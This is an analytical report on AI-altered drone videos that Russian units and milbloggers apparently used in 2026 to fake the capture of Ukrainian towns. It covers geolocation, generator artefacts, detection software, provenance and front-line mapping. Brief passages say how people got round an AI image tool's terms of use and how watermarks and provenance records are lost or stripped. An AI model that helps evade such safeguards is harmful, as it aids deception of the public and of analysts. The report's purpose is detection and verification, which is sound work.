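Ukraine's hold on the town was less secure than the denials suggest, because it could keep Russian infantry out and still be unable to supply the town by road. Russian drones covered the roads and no vehicle could get through, so journalists from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner had to walk about 30 kilometres to get in. They succeeded only on their second attempt. Their undated report, *A fresh grave behind the house*, describes streets tangled with fibre-optic cable, which some attack drones trail behind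 them so that they can't be jammed.

The Russian position improved a little after Putin's announcement. ISW recorded marginal Russian advances in the town for October, most of them probably in the second half of the month, since it had found only infiltration attempts by the 16th. In early November, nearly three weeks after the announcement, Ukrainian forces still held their defensive lines in the town, according to the Financial Times. On 30 November, the analyst Jomini of the West placed the nearest ground firmly held by Russia 1.7 kilometres from the town centre.

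According to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of ISW's 5 December assessment, the Centre grouping was still operating in the Dobropillia area. The assessment also cited a report that the Russian command had removed one of the grouping's regiment commanders over AI-altered videos. The summary does not link that officer to the October footage.

Six weeks after Putin announced the capture of Dobropillia, Russian forces were on its edge but had not taken it. They may still do so. The October claim would still have been false, but the ministry could ignore that much more easily.

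### Real soldiers in Myrnohrad

The 177th Naval Infantry Regiment published another doubtful video, supposedly from Dobropillia, in which several Russian soldiers walk through a ruined settlement and aim their rifles. People who check footage against maps found that the ruins were in Myrnohrad, a city more than 20 kilometres away and well behind Russian lines.

The main account is *Оккупанты сняли «доказательство захвата» Доброполья в 20 км от города*, which the regional news site DonPress published on 2 November 2026. It is a weak source. DonPress took the story from another Ukrainian site, Dialog.UA, and doesn't name the people who located the footage. DonPress also states that Russia captured Myrnohrad more than a year earlier, but its own archive has a March 2026 headline in which Denis Pushilin, the Russian-appointed head of the occupied region, announces the city's "liberation".

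A pro-war blogger's reaction gives the story some support. Alex Parker Returns, who lives in Canada, accepted that the soldiers were in Myrnohrad, blamed Gerasimov and called the affair a disgrace. The Lithuanian news site 15min used nearly the same words in the headline of *„Tai – tikra gėda!“* (2026), a 21 October article about Russian propagandists mocking the Dobropillia claim. If the headline quotes his post, the video was exposed within five days of Gerasimov's report, well before DonPress wrote about it.

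Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone used AI on the Myrnohrad video. The soldiers and the ruins are apparently real, and only the name of the town is false. Geolocation exposes this kind of fake, though it would have been little help against Divgen's clip. Software that looks for AI alteration would pass the Myrnohrad video as genuine.

A unit that holds plenty of ruins can also film in the wrong town with little effort or risk. On 28 October DonPress reported that Russian troops were staging videos about Dobropillia in occupied Bakhmut, some 70 kilometres to the east. That report is less well supported than the one about Myrnohrad, where at least one blogger on the Russian side conceded the point.

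## How are the videos made, and why do their locations check out?

The altered flag videos usually seem to start as real drone footage of a settlement. Reconnaissance drones fly well beyond the front, so a Russian unit can film a Ukrainian-held village without entering it. ISW found that someone then uses AI to add a soldier with a flag and splices the result with authentic clips. Its analysts also think Russian sources probably film some frontline settlements specifically to give AI models reference material.

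Others have described the same method. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile, reported in *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* that GeoConfirmed, a project that geolocates war footage, concluded that someone had added the giant soldier in the Bilyi Kolodyaz clip to a reconnaissance drone's footage. The New Voice of Ukraine reported that BBC News Ukraine's sources in the Ukrainian command said Russian units "draw" soldiers into footage of places they claim to have captured.

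These accounts agree, but ISW and GeoConfirmed inferred the method from finished clips, and the BBC's sources belong to one of the armies. The unaltered drone footage would show whether the accounts are right.

### Why geolocation finds the right place

Analysts match the roofs, road junctions and rows of trees in a drone clip to a satellite image, work out where the camera was pointing, and mark the spot where the soldier seems to stand. That spot used to be fairly reliable, because a camera records everything in front of it at once. If the houses were in Bilyi Kolodyaz, the soldier filmed among them was there too.

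An altered video is real footage of a place with an AI-generated soldier added. Analysts can still match the houses to a location, but the match verifies only the houses. They gave coordinates for the Bilyi Kolodyaz clip to six decimal places, or about ten centimetres, and had the right village. ISW also found the geolocations across its sample to be accurate, so they cannot be used to tell an authentic scene from an altered one. The notes to this finding link to posts by several mappers, apparently including the Russian project Slivochny Kapriz.

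Geolocation can still expose videos filmed in the wrong town, like the one from Myrnohrad. It can also expose a village that a model invented from a written description, because its streets won't match any map.

A correct location also does not show when a video was filmed. Exposing the Invisible, a website that teaches investigative methods, warns that armies publish drone footage for a purpose and usually give little information about when and where they filmed it. It adds that the footage may even come from a training exercise.

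Sometimes both armies have footage from the same place. *Russia and Ukraine are sending assault groups deep behind enemy lines* (2026), an article by Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, reports that Ukrainian forces raised flags in several villages along the Haichur river and farther east in mid-August. A day later, Russian forces raised their own in most of the same villages, sometimes within 100 metres of the Ukrainian ones. Correctly locating both sets of footage would not show who held the villages.

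Some of those Russian flags may never have been there. Software flagged scenes of six villages in Voin DV's video of 14 August, and four of those villages (Rybne, Krasnohirske, Zlahoda and Pryvilne) are on Meduza's list. It is unclear whether that video is the footage Meduza described.

### How a video generator works

A video generator learns from a very large number of videos paired with descriptions. Sora, one of the two models ISW links to the flag videos, used a method called diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to videos, from a light speckle to complete static, and the model learns to estimate the picture underneath. To make a new video, the model starts from static and removes a little noise at a time until a moving picture emerges.

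The software turns a written description into numbers that guide each of these steps. The model has learned which pictures tend to go with which descriptions, so each step brings the static closer to a video that fits the text.

A reference image can also constrain the video. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, an uploaded picture served as the first frame, and the model produced frames that could plausibly follow it. Sora could also edit an existing video, keeping its structure and composition while changing what the user asked for. If the reference shows a real village, the model adds the soldier and leaves the streets and roofs more or less where they were.

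The model works on many frames together, usually in a compressed form. It produces shapes and movements that tend to occur together in its training videos. Unlike the software behind a computer game, it does not build a three-dimensional village, place a man 1.8 metres tall in it and calculate how the sun falls on him. The scene is often convincing, but nothing in the process guarantees that sizes, shadows or objects will be right.

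### Giants, shadows and melting flags

Getting a person's size right is particularly hard in drone footage. In a video filmed from the street, doors and cars give a good indication of how large a person should be. From above, how large a house appears depends on the drone's height and zoom, and the model may have neither figure. It can easily add a soldier who looks natural but is far too large for the village. One researcher compared the Bilyi Kolodyaz video with a satellite image and estimated that the soldier was about three metres wide. On 24 August the milblogger Voin DV posted similarly misproportioned soldiers raising flags in Dolynka, in Zaporizhzhia Oblast.

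Shadows go wrong for a related reason. In real footage, their direction and length depend on the position of the sun and the slope of the ground. A generator has learned that people outdoors usually have a dark shape at their feet, but it doesn't calculate where it should fall. When someone adds a soldier to real footage, the new shadow also has to match those of the houses and trees. ISW found inconsistent shadows near soldiers and flags in the suspected videos.

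The same kind of error can appear where a body meets the ground. On 23 July, the Russian pro-war channel Donetskaya Pekhota ("Donetsk Infantry") described a flag video in which the soldier's legs did not touch the ground. The channel didn't publish the clip, so The Insider could report only the channel's description.

In errors of persistence, something changes or disappears between frames. A soldier filmed from high up may take up very few pixels, which the model has to fill consistently in frame after frame without a list of the objects in the scene. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes object permanence, the continued existence of things from one moment to the next, as a behaviour that "emerged" in the first Sora model when the company put more computing power into training. Such a model learns object permanence in training rather than following a rule that engineers wrote, so objects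 can still change or disappear.

The AI generation failed visibly in several flag videos. On 20 August the milblogger Southern Republic posted a clip from Mykolaipillia, in Donetsk Oblast, in which a flag melts into a roof. In another, from Khrystoforivka, the soldier vanishes from the head down, according to a Ukrainian channel cited by The Insider. The flag in that clip also unfurls without any wind. A model can learn from videos how flags unfurl and wave without calculating any force that would move them.

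Larger figures are affected too. Full Fact's *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online*, a British fact-check of a different kind of war fake, points out that the camouflage pattern on the man's sleeve changes slightly as he moves his hands. If a model produced the flag that seemed to switch edges at Dobropillia, that would be the same type of error.

Some of these errors are stronger evidence of AI than others. Someone who pasted a real soldier from one video into another by hand could also get the size or shadow wrong. But a pasted figure normally keeps its shape and pattern, so melting flags and changing fabric are better signs of AI generation.

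Visual anomalies are also likely to become rarer. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, an account of the model's abilities and risks, describes the model as having more accurate physics than earlier ones. ISW still found anomalies throughout the altered footage in summer 2026, but analysts often suspect a clip because of an anomaly, so they may have missed clips with fewer anomalies.

### Cuts, zooms and maps

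The editing gives viewers less time to notice such errors. According to ISW, the camera in the suspected videos pans away or zooms so that the soldier is visible only briefly.

Jump cuts join a close-up of a soldier waving a flag to an overview of the settlement, so that viewers take the two scenes for one event. The close-up may show too little background for anyone to locate it, while the overview shows a real place but little detail of the soldier.

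Longer montages also mix authentic scenes with altered ones, and ISW cites Voin DV's video of 14 August as an example. Software flagged scenes in six villages, and analysts geolocated other parts of the video to five more settlements that Ukraine had liberated. The parts from those five may show real soldiers, or they may be fakes that the software missed.

Several milbloggers also supplied maps or reference points with their altered videos, which made the scenes easier for others to locate. ISW thinks the makers want the videos to be easy to geolocate because a confirmed location makes them look legitimate. An independent mapper who correctly identifies the village can then unintentionally lend credibility to the false part of the video.

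None of these features proves that a clip is fake, because real drone operators also pan and zoom, editors of genuine war footage use jump cuts, and a blogger with a true claim has just as much reason to attach a map. The features are more useful as reasons to look closely at the soldier and the flag, where ISW advises analysts to search for signs of AI.

### Sora, Seedance and their replacements

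According to ISW, commercial detection software indicated that the altered footage came from two publicly available models, Sora from the American company OpenAI and Seedance from the Chinese company ByteDance. ISW doesn't name the software or say which clips came from which model.

Each generator leaves faint regularities in the pixels and movement of its videos, which can be used to identify it. In *SAGA*, Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) trained a system to recognise these regularities and tested it on videos from 19 generators. It named the exact generator with a mean accuracy of 94.99 per cent. A version trained with less focus on the hardest cases reached only 70.31 per cent, because videos from some generators were so alike. When two models are very similar, the system may identify only the developer or the model family with confidence.

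The flag videos are harder to analyze. Kundu and colleagues warn that video compression can hide or destroy the traces, and clips reposted on social media are often compressed more than once. Their system sorts videos into real footage, videos generated from text, and videos generated from an image. Real footage with one added soldier doesn't fit neatly into any category.

Other methods have scored much lower. *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026) presents a system that compares a video with stored examples and needs no training of its own. Its best match came from the right generator in only 20.5 per cent of cases, though the earlier methods in the comparison did worse. The two results come from different tests, so they are weak evidence of which system is better, but they suggest treating the names Sora and Seedance as leads. The evidence that people had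 used Sora for other war fakes is firmer, because the German broadcaster DW found clips that still carried Sora's watermark.

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, more than a month before the first clip in ISW's sample. Developers could still use the model until September through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to it. Anyone who made a flag video with Sora that summer therefore probably used the API, either directly or through another company's service. Otherwise, they generated the material before the app closed, or the detection software identified the wrong model.

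OpenAI shut down the Sora 2 models and the API on 24 September, with no direct replacement, according to its developer guide. It had announced that date for the API in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of a cull of "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity, and reports a plan to bring Sora back.

The practice continued after the closure. The Defence Ministry released its Dobropillia footage in October, and the Druzhkivka strike clip that Katola reported on appeared on 15 November. If someone made these videos with AI shortly before publishing them, they used a tool other than OpenAI's service.

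Sora's safeguards ended when Sora did. OpenAI had barred users from generating real people, rejected reference images that showed human faces, and let only approved customers edit videos they had uploaded. These rules mainly protected recognisable people. The guide's list of restrictions does not mention battlefield footage, though OpenAI may have had other filters.

ISW expected users to move to Seedance or other models, possibly including ones the Russian government develops for itself. Seedance 2.0 accepts text, images, sound and video as input, according to The Keyword's *OpenAI shuts down Sora killing Disney deal*. ISW does not discuss Seedance's safeguards. *Sora 2* (2026), a page by invideo, which sells video tools, also lists Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 3 and MiniMax-H3 as substitutes. One company's filters have limited effect because they do not apply to a competitor's service or to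 a model that users have downloaded and run on their own computers.

### Faked satellite images

ISW expects that Russian sources may next alter or generate satellite images. It cites an AI tool that Google added to Google Earth, which let users change satellite images by typing a description. Online posts appeared to show that people had got around the tool's terms of use to make fake images of military sites. An article linked in ISW's notes seems to report that Google later removed the tool, but ISW is also concerned about similar models with weak safeguards.

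Fake satellite images could do more damage than another flag video because analysts use satellite pictures to check other footage, as the researcher who measured the soldier at Bilyi Kolodyaz did. But a fake satellite image posted on Telegram might be easier to expose than a soldier added to a drone video. Commercial satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, so an analyst can look for another company's picture from about the same date, while there is rarely a second drone video of the same street at the same moment.

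In September, ISW described faked satellite images only as a possibility. The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of ISW's 5 December assessment mentions AI-altered combat videos but no satellite images. It is still unclear whether anyone has used a faked satellite image to support a Russian claim.

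## How do analysts identify the fakes, and how sure can they be?

Analysts look for visual errors in a clip, run it through detection software, and compare its claim with other evidence from the same place. Most of the known cases come from ISW's September study, which covers at least 35 suspected videos from 1 June to 30 August 2026. Software flagged at least ten of them with high confidence.

ISW doesn't say how many of the 35 clips it tested with software. The remaining 25 or so were counted because someone thought they looked wrong. They may include clips that passed, clips with middling scores and clips that were never tested.

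### The count of 35

ISW does not name its software, publish any scores or explain what it counts as high confidence. The study's notes link to about 30 Telegram posts with suspected videos but don't show which ones the software flagged. By comparing the notes with the text, readers can match only four posts to a software result. TASS and the milblogger Southern Republic published one each, the third is Voin DV's montage of 14 August, and the fourth, showing Piskunivka, apparently comes from the official channel of Russia's 3rd Combined Arms Army. The clips from Bilyi Kolodyaz, Dolynka and Mykolaipillia, which ISW uses to illustrate visual errors, are not among them.

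The notes also contain small errors. ISW reports at least eight suspected videos for June and lists eight links, but one link appears twice. The Defence Ministry post that ISW lists under early July probably dates from June, which would bring the total back to eight. ISW also dates the clip of the melting flag to 20 August in the text and 24 August in the caption. These errors do not change the general finding, but outsiders cannot fully reconstruct the count from what ISW has published.

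The use of faked videos seems to have started quickly and then grown slowly. The monthly totals of eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August exaggerate the growth, because ISW saw the first of these videos on 11 June and the June total covers only 20 days. A suspected video appeared about every 2.5 days in that period, every 2.4 days in July and every 2.1 days in August.

Press accounts often made the evidence sound firmer or the practice larger. The headline on McHardy's article said Putin's troops had been "caught" faking victories, with "allegedly" in the line below. A 24 Kanal headline in August referred to AI-generated "victories", but the summary said only that some of the clips could have been made or altered with AI. UNITED24 Media kept the word "suspicious" for the 35 videos but wrote that ISW thought the true number might be "significantly" higher, whereas ISW had written that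 it was likely higher.

ISW found 35 faked videos in 91 days, or one every 2.6 days. That is too few to call a flood, though the page description for The New Voice of Ukraine's November summary says the Russian military is flooding channels with deepfakes. Even if ISW found only a third of the fakes, the rate would be little more than one a day, while the Defence Ministry alone released at least ten flag videos on 3 July. "Flood" might better describe the number of reposts or views, but ISW didn't count those. It also didn't report how many flag videos Russian sources published in all, so the share that is fake is unknown.

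No later total seems to have appeared. UNITED24 Media still used the figure of 35 in October, as did the Financial Times in November. The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of ISW's 5 December assessment mentions the rapid spread of AI-altered videos in recent months but gives no new number.

### Which visual errors could be innocent?

Telegram and other platforms compress videos to save space. Compression software stores a complete picture only occasionally, and for the frames in between it stores mainly what has changed. It also records colour in less detail than brightness. This most degrades small, colourful, moving objects, such as a soldier with a flag filmed from a drone.

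| Error | Where ISW reports it | Could compression cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier far too large | Bilyi Kolodyaz, Dolynka | No |
| Soldier suddenly disappears | Bilyi Kolodyaz | Only if the figure is tiny or faint |
| Flag melts into a roof | Mykolaipillia | Possibly, if the flag is small and the picture poor |
| Shadows don't match | Several clips | It can blur or erase a shadow, but not turn it |
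| Jump cuts and sudden zooms | Several clips | No, but editors and drone operators make them all the time |

Size is the best of these clues, and width is the most useful measurement. ArmyInform called the soldier at Bilyi Kolodyaz six metres tall and UNITED24 Media wrote of five metres, while the researcher who used a satellite image estimated that he was three metres wide. Height can mislead because a drone camera usually looks down at an angle, so a standing man hides a strip of ground behind him, and the strip gets longer as the camera gets lower. If the camera looks down at 20 degrees, a man 1.8 metres tall hides nearly five metres of ground, and someone who compared him with a satellite image could mistake him for a giant. The camera angle doesn't stretch his width in this way, and no real soldier is three metres wide.

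ISW describes the soldiers in the Dolynka video as similarly misproportioned but gives no measurements. An analyst could check the soldiers against a car or door at about the same distance from the camera.

The flag at Mykolaipillia is more ambiguous. If poor compression had blurred a real flag into the roof, the flag should reappear in the next complete frame, provided it is still there. In an AI-generated video, the flag may stay merged with the roof or come back in a different shape. ISW has not published a frame-by-frame analysis, so readers have to trust its judgement that poor video quality does not explain what they see.

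Shadows are useful because analysts can check them without knowing the time of day. The sun is so far away that upright objects close together on level ground cast nearly parallel shadows. If a soldier's shadow and the shadow of the fence post next to him point in different directions, someone has probably added one of them to the video. But slopes and uneven rubble can bend shadows, and ISW doesn't describe the individual cases.

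ISW also doesn't report how often its analysts are wrong. They have seen a lot of war footage and may well be good at spotting fakes, but their accuracy on clips of known origin would be better evidence than their experience. Ruslan Leviev's analysis of the flag at Dobropillia is easier to check because he named a specific fault that others can look for.

People on the ground can sometimes answer a video with one of their own. Russian military channels presented a clip as proof that Russian troops had taken Mohrytsia, a village in Sumy Oblast, and Ukraine's 21st Mechanized Brigade replied with a video from one of its streets. Командиры Провала, a Russian-language site that investigates Russian commanders, described the exchange on 2 September in *Могрица против AI-фейка*. If the brigade filmed after the supposed capture, its video is good evidence against Russian control of that street. It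 does not prove that the Russian clip is AI-altered, since a real Russian soldier might have held up a flag elsewhere in the village and left.

### How detection software works

A typical detector is a neural network trained on many videos labelled as real or AI-generated. It learns differences between the two groups, including some that people cannot see. For example, generators often leave regular patterns when they enlarge a small, compressed picture to full size, and objects in their videos may change slightly from frame to frame. A camera sensor leaves its own noise across the whole picture, so a patch with different noise may have been inserted.

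The program gives each new video a score, and its maker or user chooses the score above which a video counts as fake. Lowering that threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips. A score of 95 out of 100 does not necessarily mean that 95 per cent of clips with that score are fake, unless someone has checked the scores against videos of known origin.

Flag videos are hard for detection software to judge because most of the picture is real. Many detectors shrink each frame before they analyse it. A soldier who is 40 pixels tall in a frame of 1,080 rows is only about eight pixels tall when the frame is reduced to 224 rows. A detector that examines the frame piece by piece keeps more detail, but every extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

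Traces of AI in a video also don't prove that the soldier in it was faked. If someone used an AI tool to sharpen or enlarge genuine drone footage, a detector might correctly find traces of AI throughout the video even though the soldier was really there. ISW reports that the software found certain scenes to be altered, but doesn't say which part of the picture led to that result.

Detectors also tend to do worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested them on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. It scored how well each detector separated fake from real, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than guessing. The scores of freely available video detectors fell by half compared with earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. These results are a rough guide at best to the flag videos, because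 Seedance only appeared in 2025 and detectors have also changed since then.

ISW's own experience is more recent, but ISW gives no figures. It warns in its study that the tools sometimes miss alterations obvious to a trained observer, and that suspected footage can increasingly get past them. If so, the software could flag fewer videos even as the number of fakes rises.

### The same detector on two sets of clips

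How far a flag from the software can be trusted depends partly on how many of the clips are fake. An imaginary detector, for example, might catch 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 5 per cent of real clips. These rates do not describe ISW's software.

| Result for 100 clips | If 20 are fake | If 5 are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 16 | 4 |
| Real clips wrongly flagged | 4 | about 5 |
| Fakes missed | 4 | 1 |
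| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | about 46% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but the second has so many real clips that even a small error rate produces slightly more false alarms than correct flags. Running it over everything on Russian Telegram would flag many real videos as fake. The results would be much more reliable if it were run only on clips that already looked suspicious.

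ISW's ten software-flagged videos are probably closer to that second use, because they belong to a group that analysts suspected. But ISW doesn't say whether analysts suspected them before running the software. If ISW first scanned a large amount of footage and then added whatever the software flagged to the list, the ten videos are weaker evidence.

The same arithmetic also makes it hard to infer the number of fakes from ten flags. Suppose that ISW tested all 35 clips and that *F* of them are fake. With the imaginary detector, the expected number of flags is 0.8 × *F* + 0.05 × (35 − *F*), which equals ten when *F* is 11. The analysts would then have been wrong about two-thirds of the clips. If the detector catches only 40 per cent of fakes, ten flags imply about 24 fakes. If it catches 29 per cent, all 35 clips could be fake.

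ISW warns that its tools miss visible alterations, which supports the higher counts of fakes. But the warning comes from the same analysts whose suspicions the software is meant to check, so an outside test using drone footage already known to be real or altered would help more than another count.

### Watermarks and provenance records

Fakes would be easier to identify if each video carried a label from the tool that made it. The label can be a visible watermark, which is a logo on the picture, or an invisible one, which is a faint pattern in the pixels that the company's own software can read. It can also be a provenance record, which is digitally signed information attached to the file that shows which program produced or edited it. Many AI companies and camera makers use a common standard for these records called C2PA.

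OpenAI put visible watermarks and C2PA provenance records on videos from the Sora app. DW could find Sora's watermark on other war fakes only because their makers had left it in place. ISW doesn't mention finding a watermark or provenance record in any of the suspected flag videos.

The absence of a provenance record means little, because posting a clip on Telegram can accidentally remove it. When a user uploads a clip as a video, Telegram normally compresses it again into a new file that usually lacks the old record. Sending the clip as an uncompressed file can preserve the record, but most people who post war footage want it to play immediately. A screen recording also loses the record because it copies the picture and not the file.

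An editor can crop out a logo or cover it. An invisible watermark is harder to remove and may survive moderate compression. But if someone makes a flag video by cutting a small AI-generated soldier out of one video and placing him in real drone footage, only a tiny part of the watermarked picture remains, and repeated compression may then destroy it. Generators that people run on their own computers need not add any mark.

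A provenance record could be more useful for confirming real footage. If a drone signed its recordings, analysts could check that nobody had changed them since, but a Russian unit with something to hide would have no reason to release a signed original. Even a valid signature would not prove that the soldiers had stayed in the village after the recording ended.

### The artillery clip from Druzhkivka

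The clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka, which a milblogger posted on 15 November, is harder to judge than the flag videos. Katola reported it under a headline about faked "sweeping advances", though a strike would not show that Russian troops had advanced. In October, ISW had put the nearest Russian troops at least 12 kilometres from the city, which is within range of Russia's standard howitzers. Russian guns could therefore have hit Druzhkivka even if someone altered the footage.

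The usual visual checks are also less helpful for explosions. Smoke, dust and fire have no fixed shape, and video compression distorts them because so much of the picture changes at once. An odd-looking explosion is therefore weaker evidence of a fake than a soldier who appears three metres wide.

That leaves ISW's judgement that the clip is AI-altered. The clip credits the 3rd Army Corps, which appeared in suspected videos over the summer. This is a good reason to examine the clip closely, but it is not evidence about this particular footage. A photograph of the damage, or satellite images from before and after the date, could show whether a shell had hit the place, but would not settle whether the video was genuine.

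### How footage becomes a front line

An altered video can mislead far more people if it changes a map that journalists and governments use, so mappers have to decide whether a clip is real and, if it is, what it proves.

ISW bases its maps on US Army definitions. *The Grey Zone*, by delwinstrategy, explains that an army can control an area without clearing every enemy soldier from it. The enemy may still fire into the area but cannot move ground forces through it. To "secure" an area, the army must also keep enemy fire from reaching it. By these definitions, two Russians hiding in a cellar do not end Ukrainian control of a town, and neither does Russian shelling. But if Russian groups can regularly walk through the town, Ukraine does not fully control it, even if Russia doesn't control it either.

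ISW has long distinguished ground where an army is active from ground it controls or merely claims. ISW's *Interactive Map* (2025), which covers Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region, defines an "advance" as an area where troops have operated or launched attacks but which they do not control. A separate layer shows places where one side claims to be present and ISW can neither verify nor disprove the claim. Without other evidence, a doubtful flag video would belong in this claims layer at most.

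The map also quotes more of the American definition of the forward line of own troops, which excludes small, long-range reconnaissance groups and similar stay-behind forces. That gave mappers some reason to ignore flag raids even before the methods changed. But many of the small groups that slip between Ukrainian positions are not reconnaissance troops. Some are assault troops ordered to attack drone crews or wait for reinforcements, and analysts can rarely tell from a few seconds of drone footage which kind of group has arrived.

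In ISW's August 2026 briefing, *How ISW Maps Russian Infiltrations in Ukraine*, George Barros, who directs the institute's work on open-source methods, explains why its maps now show infiltrations in a separate layer. According to UNITED24 Media, including that layer more than doubled ISW's estimate of Russia's net territorial loss for September 2026, from 80.81 to 175.18 square kilometres. The area that Russian soldiers had infiltrated but did not control therefore shrank by about 94 square kilometres that month. A map that counted all infiltrated ground as captured would have exaggerated first the Russian advance and then the retreat.

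ISW changes its interactive map during the day as information comes in, and it may reverse those changes before the day ends. A screenshot taken during the day may show a Russian gain that ISW's analysts later reject. After the unauthorised edit of November 2025, ISW began adding a note while work was under way and another when the map was final.

### DeepState's sources inside the army

DeepState uses sources in Ukrainian units along the whole front, as well as public footage. When a flag video appears, its analysts ask whether the soldiers have dug in, whether they are still alive and whether others can reinforce them. Co-founder Roman Pohorilyi described these checks in the Kyiv Independent's *Where is Ukraine’s front line?* (2025) and complained that other channels redraw their maps as soon as a flag appears. Ukrainian commanders told the newspaper that DeepState's updates usually come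 two or three days after events.

An AI-altered video can spread within minutes, but the delay gives DeepState time to ask a unit near the village whether any Russians are there. Its reliance on Ukrainian soldiers might make it too slow to admit Ukrainian losses. The best evidence against that is from 11 August 2025, when it mapped two long Russian advances near Dobropillia after a day of calls to the military. Ukraine's military leadership claimed that only a few scouts and saboteurs had got through, but then sent some of its best units to the area.

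That episode also shows a weakness in the method. The Kyiv Independent reported that false reporting inside the Ukrainian army had kept its high command from learning of the breakthrough. A unit that hides a retreat from its general may also hide it from DeepState, so DeepState needs to check each unit's account against those of other units or outside footage.

Other mappers have also changed their methods. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group describes control as relative, so an area gets the colour of whichever side generally has more of it. WarMapper's *Ukraine maps are back* replaces the grey zone with "forward operating areas", which mark confirmed Russian activity, including reconnaissance and small probing attacks, up to the farthest known point. WarMapper now takes longer to mark ground as occupied, because soldiers come and go and firm control is harder to confirm.

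These changes work well for footage of real soldiers who don't hold the ground they stand on, but less well for footage of soldiers who were never there. An analyst who believes an AI-altered video may no longer mark the village as captured, but could still mark it as infiltrated. WarMapper's forward areas are particularly vulnerable because a single false sighting could extend one by kilometres. Its updates rely mainly on a volunteer database of geolocated footage, and a correct location does not prove that the soldier is real. Its slower standard for occupied territory is more reliable because one altered clip should not be enough to meet it.

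In its 5 December assessment, ISW called AI a serious challenge for people who work from public sources. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, ISW urged them to use methods that detect AI in combat videos and keep it from affecting their conclusions. Software can be only part of this because it may often be wrong. Mappers can also wait for evidence that doesn't come from the Russian channel that posted the video, such as Ukrainian drone strikes on the supposed position or later footage of Russian troops there. But waiting can delay Ukraine's response when the soldiers are real, as they were near Dobropillia in August 2025. One Ukrainian battalion commander told the Kyiv Independent that the high command would have reacted later without DeepState's map.

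## Who makes the videos, and why?

There are two main explanations for the flag videos. One is that units and milbloggers make them on their own initiative, to hide failures or to please superiors and readers. The other is that the Kremlin or the military command directs their production as part of a campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. The published evidence points mostly to units and bloggers, but the Defence Ministry has published some of the clips, and nobody has publicly identified who made any of them.

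### ISW's two answers

In May 2026, ISW saw the flag videos' polish and use of AI as signs of a coordinated Kremlin campaign. In September, it called the making of AI footage a "grassroots" effort that did not appear widespread, centralised or standardised, but still described the use of the videos as part of a deliberate cognitive warfare campaign.

These conclusions are compatible because a campaign can use videos that its organisers neither made nor ordered. For example, the Kremlin might decide to claim a town, and the ministry might then publish footage that a unit or blogger supplied.

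The reasoning behind the May assessment is harder to reconcile with the September study. By then, ISW had linked the footage to two cheap, publicly available video generators, so a polished clip was no longer evidence of Kremlin involvement. ISW doesn't discuss the change. It also attributes the campaign to "Russian sources", which could include both the president and a Telegram blogger, so it is unclear who is supposed to be directing whom.

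In November, Daniel Mealie of ISW attributed more to the initiative of individual units. The New Voice of Ukraine, paraphrasing his remarks to the Financial Times, reported that individual units were responsible for both making and distributing the videos. That account can't be complete, since the same summary says that the ministry reposted several of them.

There is better evidence for a campaign of false claims than for one of false videos. Kyiv Post's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 16, 2026* (2026), a republished ISW bulletin, describes a clear pattern of false public statements by the Russian command, intended to influence American decisions about the peace talks. The bulletin appeared almost four months before the first reported AI flag footage, so the command would probably have claimed many of the same towns without any AI videos.

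### The units and the channels

ISW found at least ten regiments and brigades credited with the captures depicted in the suspected videos. This does not establish that the units made the videos or knew about them.

Eight of the ten units were fighting for the Fortress Belt. The other two would be the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade in the south and the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment in Kharkiv Oblast. Either explanation could account for this concentration, because commanders are under the most pressure in the belt and the organizers of a directed campaign would most want to show progress there.

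The notes to ISW's September study link to 31 different Telegram posts that ISW appears to treat as suspected fakes. The table sorts them by who posted them.

| Publisher | Posts |
|---|---|
| Voin DV, a milblogger who covers the Eastern Grouping of Forces | 10 |
| Southern Republic, a milblogger | 4 |
| Russian Defence Ministry | 3 |
| Official channels of the 3rd Combined Arms Army and the 1442nd Motorized Rifle Regiment | 3 |
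| TASS and the pro-Kremlin newspaper Izvestia | 2 |
| Seven other channels | 9 |

Voin DV accounts for almost a third of the posts. A centrally run operation would probably not depend so heavily on one blogger. But the ministry, military units and TASS account for seven posts, which is too many to dismiss as one press officer's mistake. The list is incomplete, ISW may have watched some channels more closely than others, and the channel that posted a clip did not necessarily make it.

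Voin DV repeatedly praised the 36th Brigade. According to ISW, the blogger credited it with seizing seven settlements in Dnipropetrovsk and Zaporizhzhia oblasts that were more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. The brigade has fought in that area since November 2025. ISW thinks the brigade had been exaggerating its reports since January to make up for heavy casualties and for ground lost to Ukrainian counterattacks.

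The brigade's superiors may already have known that it exaggerated its gains. On 4 March the Ukrainian military observer Kostyantyn Mashovets reported that the command of its parent formation, the 29th Combined Arms Army, had investigated the brigade and found that it had overstated how much ground it controlled. Mashovets is on the opposing side, and ISW does not explain how he learned of an internal Russian inquiry. If he is right, the brigade's false reports began before the AI videos, and Voin DV kept crediting it with captures all summer despite the inquiry.

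ISW concludes that Voin DV's posts probably helped the brigade hide its failures, but it does not show that the brigade supplied the clips. The blogger may have good contacts in the brigade, or may have chosen a unit in a sector where Russia had little good news.

The 3rd Combined Arms Army is a clearer case, because its official Telegram channel posted at least two suspected videos. In all, four suspected videos mention this army or its units, and software apparently flagged three of them, including the army's own footage from Piskunivka.

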